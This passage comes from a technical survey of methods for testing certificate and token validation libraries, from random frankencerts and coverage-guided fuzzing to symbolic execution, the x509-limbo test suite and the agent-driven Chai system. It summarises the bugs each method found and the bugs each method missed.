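MITRE, which runs the CVE system, reached the same view when it reviewed the results for CyaSSL. In *CVE ids for CyaSSL 2.9.4* (2014), it assigned CVE numbers to four of the library's failures, all false accepts. It assigned none to this case, reasoning that rejecting valid data violates the standard but is not a vulnerability.

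The misreading came up again in 2018, when a user wrote to OpenSSL's mailing list, apparently alarmed that its command-line tool had accepted a chain of this type. Dukhovni (2018), in *openssl verify accepting CA certs issued by intermediate with CA:TRUE, pathlen:0*, replied that this was the expected result, since the limit applies to the number of additional intermediates and this chain had none. By then OpenSSL gave the correct answer, unlike the version in the 2014 study.

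### A mild warning that hid a serious one

When a browser rejects a certificate, it shows the user a reason and often lets them proceed. The reason matters because some faults are worse than others. An expired certificate may only mean that an administrator forgot to renew it, but an untrusted issuer means the browser cannot verify who is at the other end, and the site may be an impostor.

Brubaker and colleagues tested this separately, using certificates with every combination of three faults: expiry, an untrusted issuer and the wrong site name. When a certificate had expired and came from an untrusted issuer, NSS reported only the expiry. Safari and Chrome on Linux had the same bug, so a user facing an impostor might see only a warning that the certificate had expired. The internet company Netcraft reported the bug in October 2013, while the researchers were preparing their paper.

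Firefox also used NSS but avoided the problem because it called the library through its own extra layer, which NSS's developers said could request a list of every error. As with the applications in the 2012 study, the interface was partly at fault, because it made an incomplete result easier to get than a complete one. GnuTLS was the only library that returned all the errors by default.

The harm to users is hard to judge. The argument assumes that people click past expiry warnings more readily than other warnings, but a large field study cited by Brubaker and colleagues found that people were less likely to click past an expiry warning than one about an untrusted issuer. This may be because expiry warnings tend to appear on sites that had worked until then.

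Every implementation correctly rejected these certificates, so comparing verdicts alone would have found no discrepancies. The researchers had to compare the reasons for rejection, which they could do only for the browsers and four libraries because the other libraries' error codes were not detailed enough.

### What the developers did

Some of the missing checks were deliberate omissions. GnuTLS once checked key usage, but its developers removed the check after complaints from people whose certificates had incorrect values. Those certificates worked in several other libraries, which did not check the field. Removing the check stopped the false rejects but allowed false accepts. The developers also argued that rejecting every certificate with an unknown critical extension would let a corporation shut out GnuTLS by putting its own extension in its certificates.

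MatrixSSL's developers planned to reject version 1 intermediates and enforce path lengths. They left checks of key usage and dates to the application, partly because embedded devices often do not know their time zone. This is defensible if applications perform these checks, but the library's own sample code compared only the day of expiry, in local time.

CyaSSL's developers promised to fix every reported problem. wolfSSL (2014), the company that makes CyaSSL, credited the researchers with finding that the library accepted unknown critical extensions. PolarSSL added checks on key usage in version 1.3.6, released in April 2014, and began comparing dates in universal time.

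GnuTLS ignored name constraints in 2014. It now enforces them, but the new code has had bugs. GnuTLS's *Advisories* describe two from April 2026. In one, the library ignored a CA's list of permitted names if the CAs above it had listed only excluded names. In the other, it compared names case-sensitively, so it could accept a name that a CA had excluded. Someone had reported the second as an ordinary bug in the project's public issue tracker before two researchers reported it as a security problem.

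### What the method missed

Within weeks of fixing the flag bug, GnuTLS disclosed the flaw described earlier, in which an error number counted as "true". Tests with eight million frankencerts had missed it because only a malformed certificate could trigger it, and every frankencert followed the X.509 grammar. Following the grammar let the frankencerts reach the later checks but left many parsing errors untested.

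The generator used only the kinds of extension found in its corpus of web server certificates, so code for handling any other kind never ran. Code that runs only in certain versions or modes of the connection protocol never ran either. Every extension value in the corpus appeared in at least one frankencert, but there were far too many combinations to try them all. A random search could easily miss a fault that depends on a particular combination, like the 2026 GnuTLS flaw with permitted and excluded names.

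A missing check can also go unnoticed because a random certificate often breaks several rules at once, and the library may reject it for breaking a different rule. To reduce this problem, Brubaker and colleagues compared the libraries' reasons for rejection, but that helped only where a library gave a specific reason.

Finally, nearly all the implementations made the same error with a CA certificate in leaf position. GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted the valid chain, but the other six libraries and the browsers rejected it. Without those two libraries in the study, the script would have recorded no disagreement.

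## Guided generation and symbolic execution

The frankencert generator picked its parts at random and did not use earlier results. Later researchers used the program under test to choose the inputs, in two ways. One is to run the program on a certificate and keep the certificate for further changes if the response is new. The other is symbolic execution, which analyzes a library's code to derive the conditions under which it accepts or rejects a certificate.

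### Coverage as a guide

Code coverage is the amount of a program's code that a test runs, measured in lines or branches (the possible outcomes of each decision). A certificate that makes the program run code no earlier certificate reached must differ from them in a way that affects the program. *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Chen and Su, 2015) introduced mucert, a tool based on this idea. It started from 1,006 real certificates supplied with the frankencert tool and measured coverage in OpenSSL.

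In each round, mucert picks one certificate at random and applies one of 37 changes, such as rewriting a date, deleting a field or inserting another certificate into the chain. New material usually comes from another real certificate, so the result is more likely to parse. The tool then measures how much of OpenSSL's code the whole set of certificates covers. The changed certificate replaces the old one if coverage has risen or stayed the same. It may also do so if coverage has fallen, with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. In Chen and Su's example, where a set covers 7,200 lines, a change that lowers coverage to 7,180 has a 52% chance of acceptance, and one that lowers it to 7,170 has a 37% chance. The run ends when coverage has not risen for a fixed number of rounds (500 or 8,000).

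Chen and Su tested six libraries and three browsers on the resulting certificates. They distinguished discrepancies only by which programs accepted or rejected a certificate, ignoring error codes. This stricter count reduces the 208 discrepancies from the 2014 study to 9. Four mucert runs with different settings, each ending with 1,006 certificates, produced 27, 26, 28 and 17 distinct discrepancies, while 1,006 frankencerts produced 5 and 100,000 produced 13. Chen and Su also say that mucert found three times as many as the original eight million frankencerts, but the 2014 study used older versions of the libraries, so it is fairer to compare the 28 from mucert's best run with the 13 from 100,000 frankencerts.

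Coverage explains only part of this gain. Chen and Su also ran a greedy version that accepted a change only if coverage rose. It covered as much of OpenSSL as mucert did but found only three or four distinct discrepancies, presumably because it rejected most changes and so left most of the original certificates unaltered. A version that made random changes without measuring coverage also found four. Mucert kept changing its certificates after coverage levelled off at about 400 rounds, and most of its discrepancies came from the sets it produced between rounds 1,200 and 2,500.

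Guided generation was slow. The mucert runs took between two hours and the four-day limit, while generating 100,000 frankencerts took about six minutes. Not all the discrepancies were bugs. Chen and Su tested browsers partly by importing certificates into them, and Chrome's security team replied that Chrome skips validation in this case because importing a certificate by hand means trusting it. Chen and Su knew of no real attack that used any of their discrepancies, but their reports led mbed TLS (formerly PolarSSL) to reject certificates that contain the same extension twice, which the standard forbids.

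### Differences as a guide

Coverage in OpenSSL does not show how other libraries respond. *NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) keeps an input if it produces a new combination of responses across all the programs under test. In the paper's toy example, two programs check a file's version number, and the starting inputs are 7, 0 and 1. A coverage-guided tool discards 1 because 7 and 0 together already ran all the code it runs, but NEZHA keeps it because no earlier input sent the two programs down that pair of paths. Adding one to it gives 2, which one program accepts and the other rejects. On six certificate libraries, NEZHA found 521 discrepancies, against 10 for frankencerts and 19 for mucert from the same starting certificates. This count treats each combination of error codes as a separate discrepancy, so 521 is not the number of bugs. The version of NEZHA that found them needs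 detailed error codes. When the researchers limited three libraries to 16 codes, it found no discrepancies, so it would probably do badly on a verifier that answers only accept or reject.

Nie, Wan and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches directly in *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. The team included Chen and Su, and its tool, transcert, is the successor to mucert. Transcert groups certificates by how many lines and branches of OpenSSL run when it checks them. When transcert changes a certificate, it records which group the new one falls into. It then favors groups it has seldom used and whose certificates have often moved to other groups when changed.

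Over 10,000 rounds on five libraries, transcert found an average of 71 unique differences, compared with 6 for frankencerts, 31 for a version using mucert's kind of guidance, and 50 for NEZHA. Nie and colleagues had to rebuild NEZHA because the original no longer compiled, and they gave it transcert's own set of changes, so its result only roughly indicates how the original tool would perform. When each tool ran for one hour instead, NEZHA found 40 differences and transcert found 31, because measuring coverage made each of transcert's rounds take about eight seconds.

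| Study | Guided generation | Frankencerts | What counts as distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Su | Up to 28 from 1,006 certificates | 5 from 1,006; 13 from 100,000 | Pattern of accepts and rejects |
| Petsios and colleagues | 521 from 10 million inputs | 10 from 10 million | Combination of error codes |
| Nie and colleagues, equal rounds | 71 from 10,000 rounds | 6 from 10,000 | Combination of results and error messages |
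| Nie and colleagues, one hour | 31 from 443 rounds | 6 from 105,882 | Combination of results and error messages |

Figures in different rows are not comparable because the studies counted differently and used different libraries. Within each row, guided generation found more than frankencerts did. Chen, Diao and colleagues (2018), in *DRLGENCERT*, trained a neural network to choose each change to a certificate based on the results of the previous one. The network turned 84,661 of 181,900 starting certificates into ones that made libraries disagree, which led the researchers to 23 flaws.

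Nie and colleagues traced the differences they found to 17 root causes, 11 of which they believe nobody had reported before. One involved a chain in which the intermediate's name and the issuer's name in the certificate below it were both blank. OpenSSL matched the two blanks and accepted the chain, while the other four libraries rejected it. Six more causes involved revocation lists, which earlier studies had mostly left out. For example, two libraries ignored a revocation whose date was in the future, and so accepted a certificate that its CA had revoked.

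Mutation can only work with what the starting certificates contain. None in this study had name constraints, so transcert never tested the rules about them. It missed 339 of the 459 rules that the researchers took from the standard, 165 of them because the starting certificates lacked the necessary fields or values.

### Deriving the conditions from the code

These tools all test one certificate at a time, while symbolic execution can describe whole classes of certificates at once. Brubaker and colleagues had judged that symbolic execution would not scale to certificate validation. *SymCerts* (Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2017) made it practical for small libraries by leaving only some parts of each certificate unknown.

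A SymCert is an ordinary certificate chain, usually of three certificates, with selected values replaced by unknowns. X.509 stores each item as a type, a length and a value, and only the values are made unknown. If the lengths were unknown too, the parser would have no fixed point at which to stop reading, and the analysis would run out of memory.

The symbolic execution engine KLEE then ran each library's validation code on the SymCerts. When a decision in the code depended on an unknown, KLEE used a solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or shows that there are none. If both outcomes were possible, KLEE followed both. For each path, it recorded whether the library accepted the chain and the conditions that led to that result. Together, the accepting paths describe the set *A* of chains that the library accepts, and the rejecting paths describe the set *R*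 that it rejects.

A simplified date check shows how the researchers used these sets. In this example, the current year is 2017 and a certificate has two unknown two-digit years, a start year *S* and an expiry year *E*. Under the standard, 00 to 49 mean 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 mean 1950 to 1999. Library 2 follows this rule and checks both years. Library 1 checks only *E* and wrongly interprets values from 50 to 95 as years in the 2000s.

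In library 1, the first decision is whether *E* is below 96. If it is, the year is 2000 + *E*, and the code then tests whether that year is before 2017. If *E* is 96 or more, the year falls between 1996 and 1999, so the certificate has expired and the solver rules out acceptance. That leaves three paths:

- *E* ≤ 16: reject
- 17 ≤ *E* ≤ 95: accept
- *E* ≥ 96: reject

*S* does not appear in any of these conditions, so its value cannot change the answer, which means library 1 never checks the start date. A text search for the unknown's name reveals this without a second library for comparison, so it can expose a check that every library lacks. For example, it showed that neither PolarSSL 1.2.8 nor tropicSSL, which started as a copy of PolarSSL's code, checked the start date.

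Once the researchers had identified a missing check, they could give that field an ordinary value and look for other faults. In the toy example, setting *S* to 10 (meaning 2010) leaves these conditions:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Library 1 | *A*₁: 17 ≤ *E* ≤ 95 | *R*₁: *E* ≤ 16 or *E* ≥ 96 |
| Library 2 | *A*₂: 17 ≤ *E* ≤ 49 | *R*₂: *E* ≤ 16 or *E* ≥ 50 |

The solver now searches for a certificate in *A*₁ ∩ *R*₂, the set that library 1 accepts and library 2 rejects. Any *E* from 50 to 95 qualifies. If the solver returns 80, library 1 reads it as 2080 and library 2 reads it as 1980. The opposite set, *A*₂ ∩ *R*₁, is empty, so library 2 accepts nothing that library 1 rejects.

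With real libraries, Chau and colleagues paired each accepting path from one library with each rejecting path from another and used the solver to check whether a single certificate could satisfy both. When the solver found such a certificate, they built it and sent it to real client programs to check for false alarms caused by their simplifications. They still had to read the code and the standard to decide which library was wrong.

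### Results from nine implementations

The nine implementations came from four families of code: axTLS, MatrixSSL, CyaSSL with its successor wolfSSL, and PolarSSL with mbed TLS and tropicSSL. Chau and colleagues found 48 instances of noncompliance, counting a fault once for each implementation that had it. Implementations had between one instance (mbed TLS 2.1.4) and ten (tropicSSL). Newer versions generally had fewer. For example, CyaSSL 2.7.0 had seven and wolfSSL 3.6.6 had two. Extracting the conditions on an ordinary laptop took a minute or two for most libraries and about an hour for two of them.

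The century error in the toy example has occurred in real libraries. MatrixSSL 3.7.2 read every two-digit year below 96 as a year in the 2000s, so a certificate that expired in 1995 appeared valid until 2095. TropicSSL had the same error for years below 90, and axTLS read 1950 as 2050. *Analyzing Semantic Correctness of Security-critical Algorithm Implementations with Symbolic Execution* (Chau, 2019) lists CVE numbers for the errors in MatrixSSL and axTLS, which the developers of both libraries have fixed.

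Comparing libraries also exposed a fault in how wolfSSL 3.6.6 and MatrixSSL 3.7.2 checked what a key may be used for. Each purpose has an identifier made of several bytes, and both libraries compared only the sum of those bytes. Two different purposes can have the same sum, so a certificate issued for a private purpose could pass as one for identifying a server. A search for unchecked fields would not have found this fault, because both libraries checked the field that lists a key's purposes.

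tropicSSL treated a path length of zero on the trusted root as no limit, when it should have forbidden any further intermediate certificates. The library used zero internally for "no limit" and was supposed to add one to any real limit to distinguish it from "no limit", but a missing character in the code made it add one to the value's memory address instead. As with *NostrAgent*'s empty list of resources, the problem came from using an ordinary value to mean "unrestricted".

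Some faults were false rejects. CyaSSL 2.7.0 rejected a certificate at the exact second it became valid, because its "earlier than" test also returned true for equal times. Brubaker and colleagues had tested the same version without reporting this fault. Chau and colleagues suggest that random tests would seldom hit such a boundary, whereas a solver can find it directly from the conditions.

The search for missing fields could also fail. PolarSSL 1.2.8 never used the key usage fields to decide whether the key was suitable, but it did read them and check their form, so they appeared in its conditions. Chau and colleagues found the omission only by comparing PolarSSL with other libraries.

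### Correcting the 2014 results

Three of the nine implementations were also in the frankencert study: CyaSSL 2.7.0, PolarSSL 1.2.8 and MatrixSSL 3.4.2. Chau and colleagues confirmed many of that study's findings, including that CyaSSL and MatrixSSL accepted unknown critical extensions. But they showed that one of the study's claims about CyaSSL and PolarSSL was wrong.

Brubaker and colleagues counted CyaSSL and PolarSSL among the six libraries that misread a path length of zero and so rejected a valid chain ending in a CA's certificate, but neither could have rejected a chain for that reason. Tests with ordinary certificates confirmed that CyaSSL ignored path lengths completely. PolarSSL checked the path length only on the trusted root, not on intermediates, and did not check whether the last certificate belonged to a CA.

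The 2014 study had therefore reported a false reject where the real fault was a false accept. It listed only MatrixSSL as failing to enforce path lengths, but CyaSSL and PolarSSL also let a CA create intermediates that its own certificate prohibited. MITRE had not given CyaSSL a CVE number for the supposed false reject, but MITRE's reasoning does not apply to a library that ignores the path length limit.

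The number of libraries that misread the rule falls from six to at most four of the eight. Chau and colleagues did not retest the other four or the browsers. This does not make majority voting look better, since three of the four libraries that would accept the valid chain would do so only because they failed to enforce the limit.

Chau and colleagues think random testing misled the earlier researchers because other faults in those frankencerts caused the rejections. A false accept is easier to interpret, since the library accepted the certificate despite every fault in it. Random testing therefore gives more reliable evidence that a library accepted an invalid certificate than of why it rejected one.

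### The costs of symbolic execution

This method needs the source code, so outsiders could not use it on a closed product such as Windows. The researchers also had to add as many as 75 lines of code to each library, mainly to hold the date constant and replace the cryptography.

They chose small libraries, mostly for embedded devices, with about 14,000 to 104,000 lines of code. Even so, the analysis exhausted the computer's resources when they left every field of a single certificate unknown. Brubaker and colleagues were therefore right that plain symbolic execution would not scale.

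To make the analysis manageable, Chau and colleagues treated some fields as independent. They left the dates unknown in one set of runs and the other fields unknown in another. The standard supports this separation, but a programmer can link two unrelated checks by mistake, as in the 2025 Go bug. The separate runs could miss a mistake that made the date check depend on another field.

Other simplifications hid whole classes of bug. The researchers shortened each part of a name to one byte, so they could not have found the null-character bug of 2009. They also fixed the lengths of fields, so they tested the parser only lightly. They left out host names and revocation, and they replaced the signature check with a stand-in that always succeeded. Like the valid signatures on frankencerts, the stand-in let the analysis reach the other checks, but it also prevented the analysis from finding faults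 in the signature check itself.

Chau describes a follow-up study that filled this last gap by examining the code that verifies one common type of RSA signature in 15 implementations, including OpenSSL and GnuTLS. Restricting the analysis to this one task made it feasible to analyze larger libraries. Several implementations accepted malformed signatures, and the exploitable flaws received six new CVE numbers, all for axTLS and two programs for secure network connections, Openswan and strongSwan.

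## Test suites written from the standard: x509-limbo and the study of names

Testers can also use the written standard to work out the right answer for each certificate, then check every library's answer against it. This exposes even the errors that all the libraries share.

### Turning rules into certificates

Internet standards mark their requirements with fixed keywords such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY, so a program can pick out the sentences that contain rules. Cong Tian, Chu Chen and colleagues built a tool called RFCcert that does this. In their patent on the method, *RFC-directed differential testing method of certificate validation in SSL/TLS implementations* (2021), the program collects rules from RFC 5280 and a later update to it, and sets aside those that apply only to CAs. If a certificate can break a rule, the program builds one that does, which a verifier should reject. If a rule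 instead describes how a verifier should treat a certain kind of certificate, the program builds a certificate of that kind and records what each library does with it.

The patent describes testing 14 implementations against three rules. Two say that software SHOULD recognize certain extensions and SHOULD handle an explanatory text of more than 200 characters. The implementations disagreed on the test certificates for both rules, but SHOULD is only a recommendation, so either result was allowed. A certificate states its signature algorithm in two places, and the third rule says the two MUST match. NSS, Chrome and Internet Explorer accepted a certificate in which the two differed. Google confirmed this as a security vulnerability and fixed it, and Microsoft confirmed the bug. Ordinary differential testing would have reported three discrepancies without showing that only one was an error.

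The program finds rules by matching words and phrases from lists that people have to supply. Nie and colleagues also note that extracting and formalizing the rules takes human effort.

### One file for many libraries

People write the test cases in x509-limbo, a suite that began as a by-product of a new certificate validator. Python programs had mostly relied on OpenSSL to validate certificates, and the security company Trail of Bits spent eight months writing a replacement with the maintainers of Python's *cryptography* library. As Trail of Bits' *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* explains, the team wrote the tests first and ran them on existing validators. The results gave the team a baseline for its own code and showed which rules other libraries already ignored, so the team could justify relaxing those rules too.

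Woodruff (2024), in *Implementing X.509 Path Validation for Python*, reports that the core of the chain-building code took fewer than 400 lines. The hardest part, he reports, was deciding how far the new validator could depart from other validators before it broke things for users.

Each test case contains the trusted roots, the untrusted intermediates, the leaf certificate and the expected result, success or failure. It can also fix the time of the check, so that the result doesn't change when a stored certificate expires. Other optional settings are the expected site name, the permitted key purposes, the maximum chain length and any revocation lists. Go's *x509limbo* (2026), which documents the format, also describes tags for optional features. These let a library skip cases that need a feature it lacks, such as support for revocation lists. Another field lists any cases that contradict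 the current one.

Several organizations, including Netflix (BetterTLS), Google and the US standards institute NIST, had already written suites of this kind, but each used its own format. Trail of Bits converted the BetterTLS cases, added its own and put them all in a single data file. Trail of Bits' *x509 limbo* describes the published schema that developers can use to read the file. Each library then needs only a short adapter that loads a case, calls the validator and compares the answers.

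The suite soon showed differences among Go's standard library, OpenSSL and two validators written in Rust. Woodruff lists false accepts and false rejects, many involving name constraints, as well as a memory error in GnuTLS triggered by a long certificate chain (CVE-2024-28835).

The suite at first missed several bugs in the new Python validator, including mistakes in checking the strength of root keys and in handling time zones. The team added a test case for each bug, and the new cases revealed bugs in other libraries. This is a clear advantage of a shared test file over private tests, because developers can use a bug found in one library to test all the others.

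### The exceptions in Go and Python

Go adopted x509-limbo in 2026, and version 1.27, released in August, includes the code for reading it. The change that introduced the tests (*crypto/internal/cryptotest*) also deleted Go's separate harness for BetterTLS, because x509-limbo already contained that whole suite.

Go's developers adopted the suite before their validator passed every case. Trail of Bits had been running it on Go for some time, so the developers marked the known mismatches as tolerated and let any new mismatch fail the test. Go (2026) lists 52 tolerated cases, each with a reason or an issue number. In 48 of them, Go accepts a chain that it should reject according to the suite, and in the other four it rejects a chain that it should accept. In python-cryptography, the list in *test_limbo.py* names 13 cases, and the test also skips every case that has any of eight tags.

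Most of the 48 unexpected accepts have a reasonable explanation. Nine concern the common name, an old field that browsers once compared with the site's address. Industry rules still restrict what it may contain, but Go doesn't use it to match a site, so a bad value cannot make Go match the wrong one. Eight of the 52 exceptions carry a to-do note. One of these is for a CA certificate with a blank name, which Go accepts but its developers may later decide to reject.

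Many of the other exceptions arise because public websites are subject to both RFC 5280 and the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers. In the table, "the profile" means the Baseline Requirements, and "self-issued" describes a CA certificate whose issuer and subject have the same name, as can happen when a CA changes its key.

| Chain | Written rule | Go | Python | Reason for the exception |
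|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CA's certificate in the leaf position | The standard implicitly permits it; the profile forbids it | Accepts | Rejects | Go: a ban may break sites whose only certificate is a self-signed issuer. Python: the profile forbids it |
| Extra self-issued intermediates beyond the path length | The standard permits them | Rejects | Rejects | Go: the standard's rule weakens the limit |
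| A serial number of zero | The standard forbids it but asks verifiers to handle it gracefully | Accepts | Accepts | Some trusted roots have one |
| A root that lacks an identifier for its own key | The standard requires the identifier | Accepts | Accepts | Go: rejection would break trusted roots |

In 2014, libraries disagreed about chains with a CA certificate in the leaf position. x509-limbo has one case for this kind of chain under the standard, which expects acceptance, and another under the profile, which expects rejection. Go tolerates a mismatch on the profile's case, and Python skips the standard's case. Both libraries behave as their developers intend, so "passes x509-limbo" means little unless the reader knows which cases were skipped and which mismatches were tolerated.

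For self-issued intermediates, however, both libraries knowingly break the standard's rule to be stricter. Trail of Bits remarks that almost no software follows that rule.

The suite's expected answers also depend partly on judgement. Two cases contain so many name constraints that some validators would take far too long to process them. The chains comply with the standard, but the expected result is rejection because slower validators hit a safety limit. Go processes both without trouble and accepts them. In another case, the check happens a fraction of a second after the expiry time. According to its description, neither reading of the standard is clearly correct, but the file still has to contain one answer.

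The two libraries also apply their exceptions differently. Python skips excepted cases altogether. Go runs them, but for most of them its test passes whether the validator accepts or rejects, so running them can reveal little beyond a crash. Developers would get no warning from either list if the behavior behind an exception changed. Python's tags add another risk, because a new case with one of the eight tags is skipped without anyone deciding that it should be. The comments are still useful because they show which departures from the rules are deliberate.

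### Names in 23 libraries

While building the chain, a verifier checks that the issuer named in each certificate is the subject of the certificate above it. At the end, it checks that the leaf certificate names the site the user wanted. Sun, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unnecessary Complexity of Names in X.509 and Their Impact*, tested both name checks in 23 open-source libraries written in nine programming languages. They found 119 deviations from the standards.

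X.509 allows several kinds of text in a name, each with its own characters and encoding, so two names can be equivalent even though their bytes differ. The standard therefore requires a verifier to canonicalize the names in a chain, using a procedure called stringprep, before comparing them. Stringprep converts the text to Unicode, puts equivalent characters into one form, checks for forbidden characters, and removes characters that don't affect the comparison, such as redundant spaces and certain control characters.

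No library fully implemented stringprep. A few seemed to implement part of it, but at least one, axTLS, did so by accident. It ignored null characters at the end of a name, as stringprep requires, only because it stopped reading at the first null. It therefore also ignored any letters after the null, the same mistake browsers made in 2009.

Libraries broke other rules almost as often. Eighteen accepted names with a field of zero length, 16 accepted chains in which the issuer's name was blank, and 12 treated text of different types as a match when the standard does not. Every library tested on site names accepted characters that a domain name cannot contain.

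The study used existing methods. A simple script generated 2,299 certificate chains from combinations of text types and characters, and the researchers added 31 tests of site names. Another program repeatedly altered names, keeping the alterations that some library accepted, and produced about 164,000 more tests. For libraries written in C, the researchers also used symbolic execution. To judge the results, they sorted possible inputs into classes that the standards require a verifier to accept or reject, and a person examined the inputs that at least one library had accepted. That examination took less than eight hours for the altered names.

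### How the faults escaped earlier tests

Sun and colleagues note that differential testing is a poor way to find the missing stringprep step because practically every library omits it. Earlier researchers missed other faults because they paid little attention to names. Most studies varied many parts of a certificate at once, so other problems could hide how a library treated the name. SymCerts used one-byte names, which left little to compare. HVLearn, a 2017 tool, focused on site names but tried only legal characters. Symbolic execution could not analyze the comparison of issuer names in four of the libraries because their code compared hashes of the names, and the solver would have had to break the hash function.

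More random certificates would not have helped much. Sun and colleagues reran the frankencert generator on their own starting certificates. Two million frankencerts reached 3,211 lines of GnuTLS and 6,324 lines of OpenSSL, and eight million reached the same number. The researchers' own tests together reached 3,530 and 6,565 lines. The gain is modest for a study that found so many deviations, partly because when a library omits a step, there is no code for a test to reach.

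Some of the 119 deviations were already known. HVLearn's developers had reported some of those involving wildcards, the asterisks that let one certificate cover many subdomains, but they had remained in the libraries for years.

### Which deviations matter

Sun and colleagues consider most faults in comparing issuer names harmless to security, because the name only helps the verifier find a candidate for the next certificate in the chain. The verifier must still check the signature with that candidate's key, so matching the wrong CA's name wastes some time but the signature check fails. If the verifier fails to match the right CA's name, it may reject a valid chain.

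No later signature check would catch a mistake in comparing the name in a certificate with the site's name, so a wrong match could let the holder of one certificate impersonate another site. The worst example was in phpseclib, a PHP library, which interpreted the name in a certificate as a search pattern, so a name made of pattern symbols could match sites that the certificate did not mention. The developers fixed this error. It received a CVE number, as did an error in wolfSSL that made the library read past the end of a site name in memory.

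Sun and colleagues did not attempt a complete attack. An attacker would first need a CA to issue a certificate with an unusual name, and whether a CA would do so depends on its own checks. The researchers still recommend that libraries reject such names themselves, because CAs make mistakes.

### The case for simpler identifiers

Sun and colleagues blame the standard more than the developers for these results. BearSSL's author told them that the tables stringprep needs would take up too much memory on small devices. OpenSSL's developers agreed that their handling of one old text type was not ideal, but did not consider it a security problem. That text type appeared in only 212 of the two million certificate chains the researchers sampled, so every library has to deal with a feature that almost nobody uses.

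The argument is persuasive for stringprep, where every team failed to meet the same requirement. It explains the two faults with CVE numbers less well, because treating a name as a search pattern and reading past the end of a buffer are ordinary programming errors. The researchers accept that some of their findings are such errors. A simpler format would leave fewer places for them but would not eliminate them.

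Sun and colleagues propose building chains by comparing key identifiers instead of names. A CA's certificate contains a short identifier for its own key, usually a hash, and each certificate it issues repeats that identifier. The verifier would only have to check that the two are equal, so it would no longer need stringprep. The standard already requires CAs to include both identifiers. The VPN program strongSwan already builds chains this way and only prints a warning if the names don't match.

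The lists of exceptions show why the rest of X.509 cannot easily follow. Go and Python accept CA certificates without these identifiers because some trusted roots and intermediates lack them. A verifier that depended on them would reject chains that work today.

A new credential format has no old certificates to support, so it can require such identifiers from the start. Asor's design for agents similarly puts a hash of the parent credential in each child. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a security-critical format should favor simplicity over rarely used options, and that designers can make stricter rules if they write for one application instead of many.

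Hashes cannot replace every name. A user who wants to buy from a particular shop starts with the shop's name, and software must compare it with the name in a credential. Sun and colleagues recommend that the standards for site names in certificates state exactly which characters and text types a verifier may accept, and that verifiers stop falling back on the old common name. RFC 9525, a newer standard for checking site names, has already removed that fallback.

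## Chai: AI agents search for disagreements in X.509, JWT and SAML libraries

The certificate generators described so far relied on code written specifically for X.509, so testing another kind of credential meant starting again. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, instead used AI agents to choose the tests and applied the same design to X.509 certificates, JSON Web Tokens and SAML assertions.

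### Tokens and assertions

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short piece of signed text. Its header names the signature algorithm, its payload contains statements called claims, and its signature covers both. Common claims give the issuer, the expiry time and the intended recipient, called the audience. A website that receives a token normally uses a library to check the signature, then reads the claims to decide what the sender may do. A SAML assertion does much the same job in XML, a more elaborate text format. One service, such as a company's login system, signs a statement about a user, and other services rely on it.

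Agent payments already depend on JWTs. In AP2, the shop signs the checkout as a JWT, and receipts are also JWTs. The mandates are SD-JWTs, a variant that lets the holder disclose only some of the claims. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) carries the same mandates. If a shop checks mandates with a general JWT library, its verifier inherits that library's faults.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Time Bomb*, tested 43 JWT libraries in ten programming languages. They wrote a grammar for tokens by hand from the standards, and extended it so that their generator could compute signatures. Of 100,000 tokens, 9,383 made the libraries disagree. The researchers grouped these into 442 distinct cases and examined them by hand. They found 31 vulnerabilities in 17 libraries, but 23 of these only let an attacker exhaust a server's memory or processor, and the researchers detected them by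 measuring resource use, not by comparing the libraries' answers. The other eight could let someone forge a token. Two libraries, for example, used whatever algorithm the token's header named without checking that the key was meant for it. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft of new internet guidance, requires libraries to make that check and acknowledges contributions from members of Yang's team.

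### How Chai searches

AI systems that look for memory errors can confirm or dismiss each suspected bug automatically, because instrumentation can detect when a program misuses memory. No such tool exists for detecting when a verifier wrongly accepts a bad token. An agent can argue that the code is wrong, but an expert then has to judge every argument. Chai instead looks for disagreements between libraries, because a program can establish with certainty that two libraries gave different answers.

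Chai starts each search by sending a valid message to every library to confirm that they all give the same result. An agent then proposes a change to the message, chosen from a fixed catalogue. A separate program, the builder, makes the change, encodes the message and signs it. Every library receives the same bytes through a small adapter, which reports whether the library accepted the message, any reason for rejecting it, and the identity that the library read from it. The agent sees these results before proposing another change. It can also consult an index of past vulnerabilities in the libraries under test. One message tests all the JWT libraries at once, whereas an agent reading source code would have to start again for each library.

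The builder always produces the same message from the same proposal, so if a disagreement disappears when Chai repeats the test, the cause must be randomness in a library. Chai then removes the changes one at a time, restoring only those that affect the results. This leaves the smallest set of changes that still makes the libraries disagree, and avoids much of the confusion caused by frankencerts that broke several rules at once.

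Agents running in parallel kept returning to the best-known attacks because they used the same model and the same index. To widen the search, Chai divides the work into units, each pairing one part of the protocol's security with one kind of change. An agent must reserve a unit before working on it. After every unit has had one turn, Chai favors those that have produced the most new behavior, with no credit for repeated results. It also gives each unit a bonus that grows the longer the unit has waited.

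### Four classes of disagreement

Villa and colleagues sort disagreements by what an attacker could do with them. They assume an attacker who can send any message to the verifier but holds no signing keys and has no privileged position.

| Class | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The attacker can defeat a security decision in the library as people use it | Report to the developers |
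| Security bug | The library breaks the standard, but an attack needs something more, such as an unusual configuration or a partly trusted accomplice | Report to the developers |
| Ambiguity | The standard leaves room for choice, or the developers chose the behavior deliberately, so each library is defensible | Search for applications that rely on the missing check |
| Non-actionable difference | No effect on security | None |

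A widely used PHP library for JWTs converted a malformed audience claim into a form that its own check treated as valid, so a token meant for one recipient could pass at another. In an agent's credential, the audience might be the one shop where the user allowed purchases. Villa and colleagues put this fault in the second class, security bugs, because an attacker could not exploit it alone. A trusted signer would first have to issue a token with the malformed claim.

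A classifier does the initial sorting, and a person reviews every report before it goes to developers. The boundaries between classes still depend on judgement. For instance, GnuTLS's deliberate removal of its key usage check fits the second and third classes about equally well.

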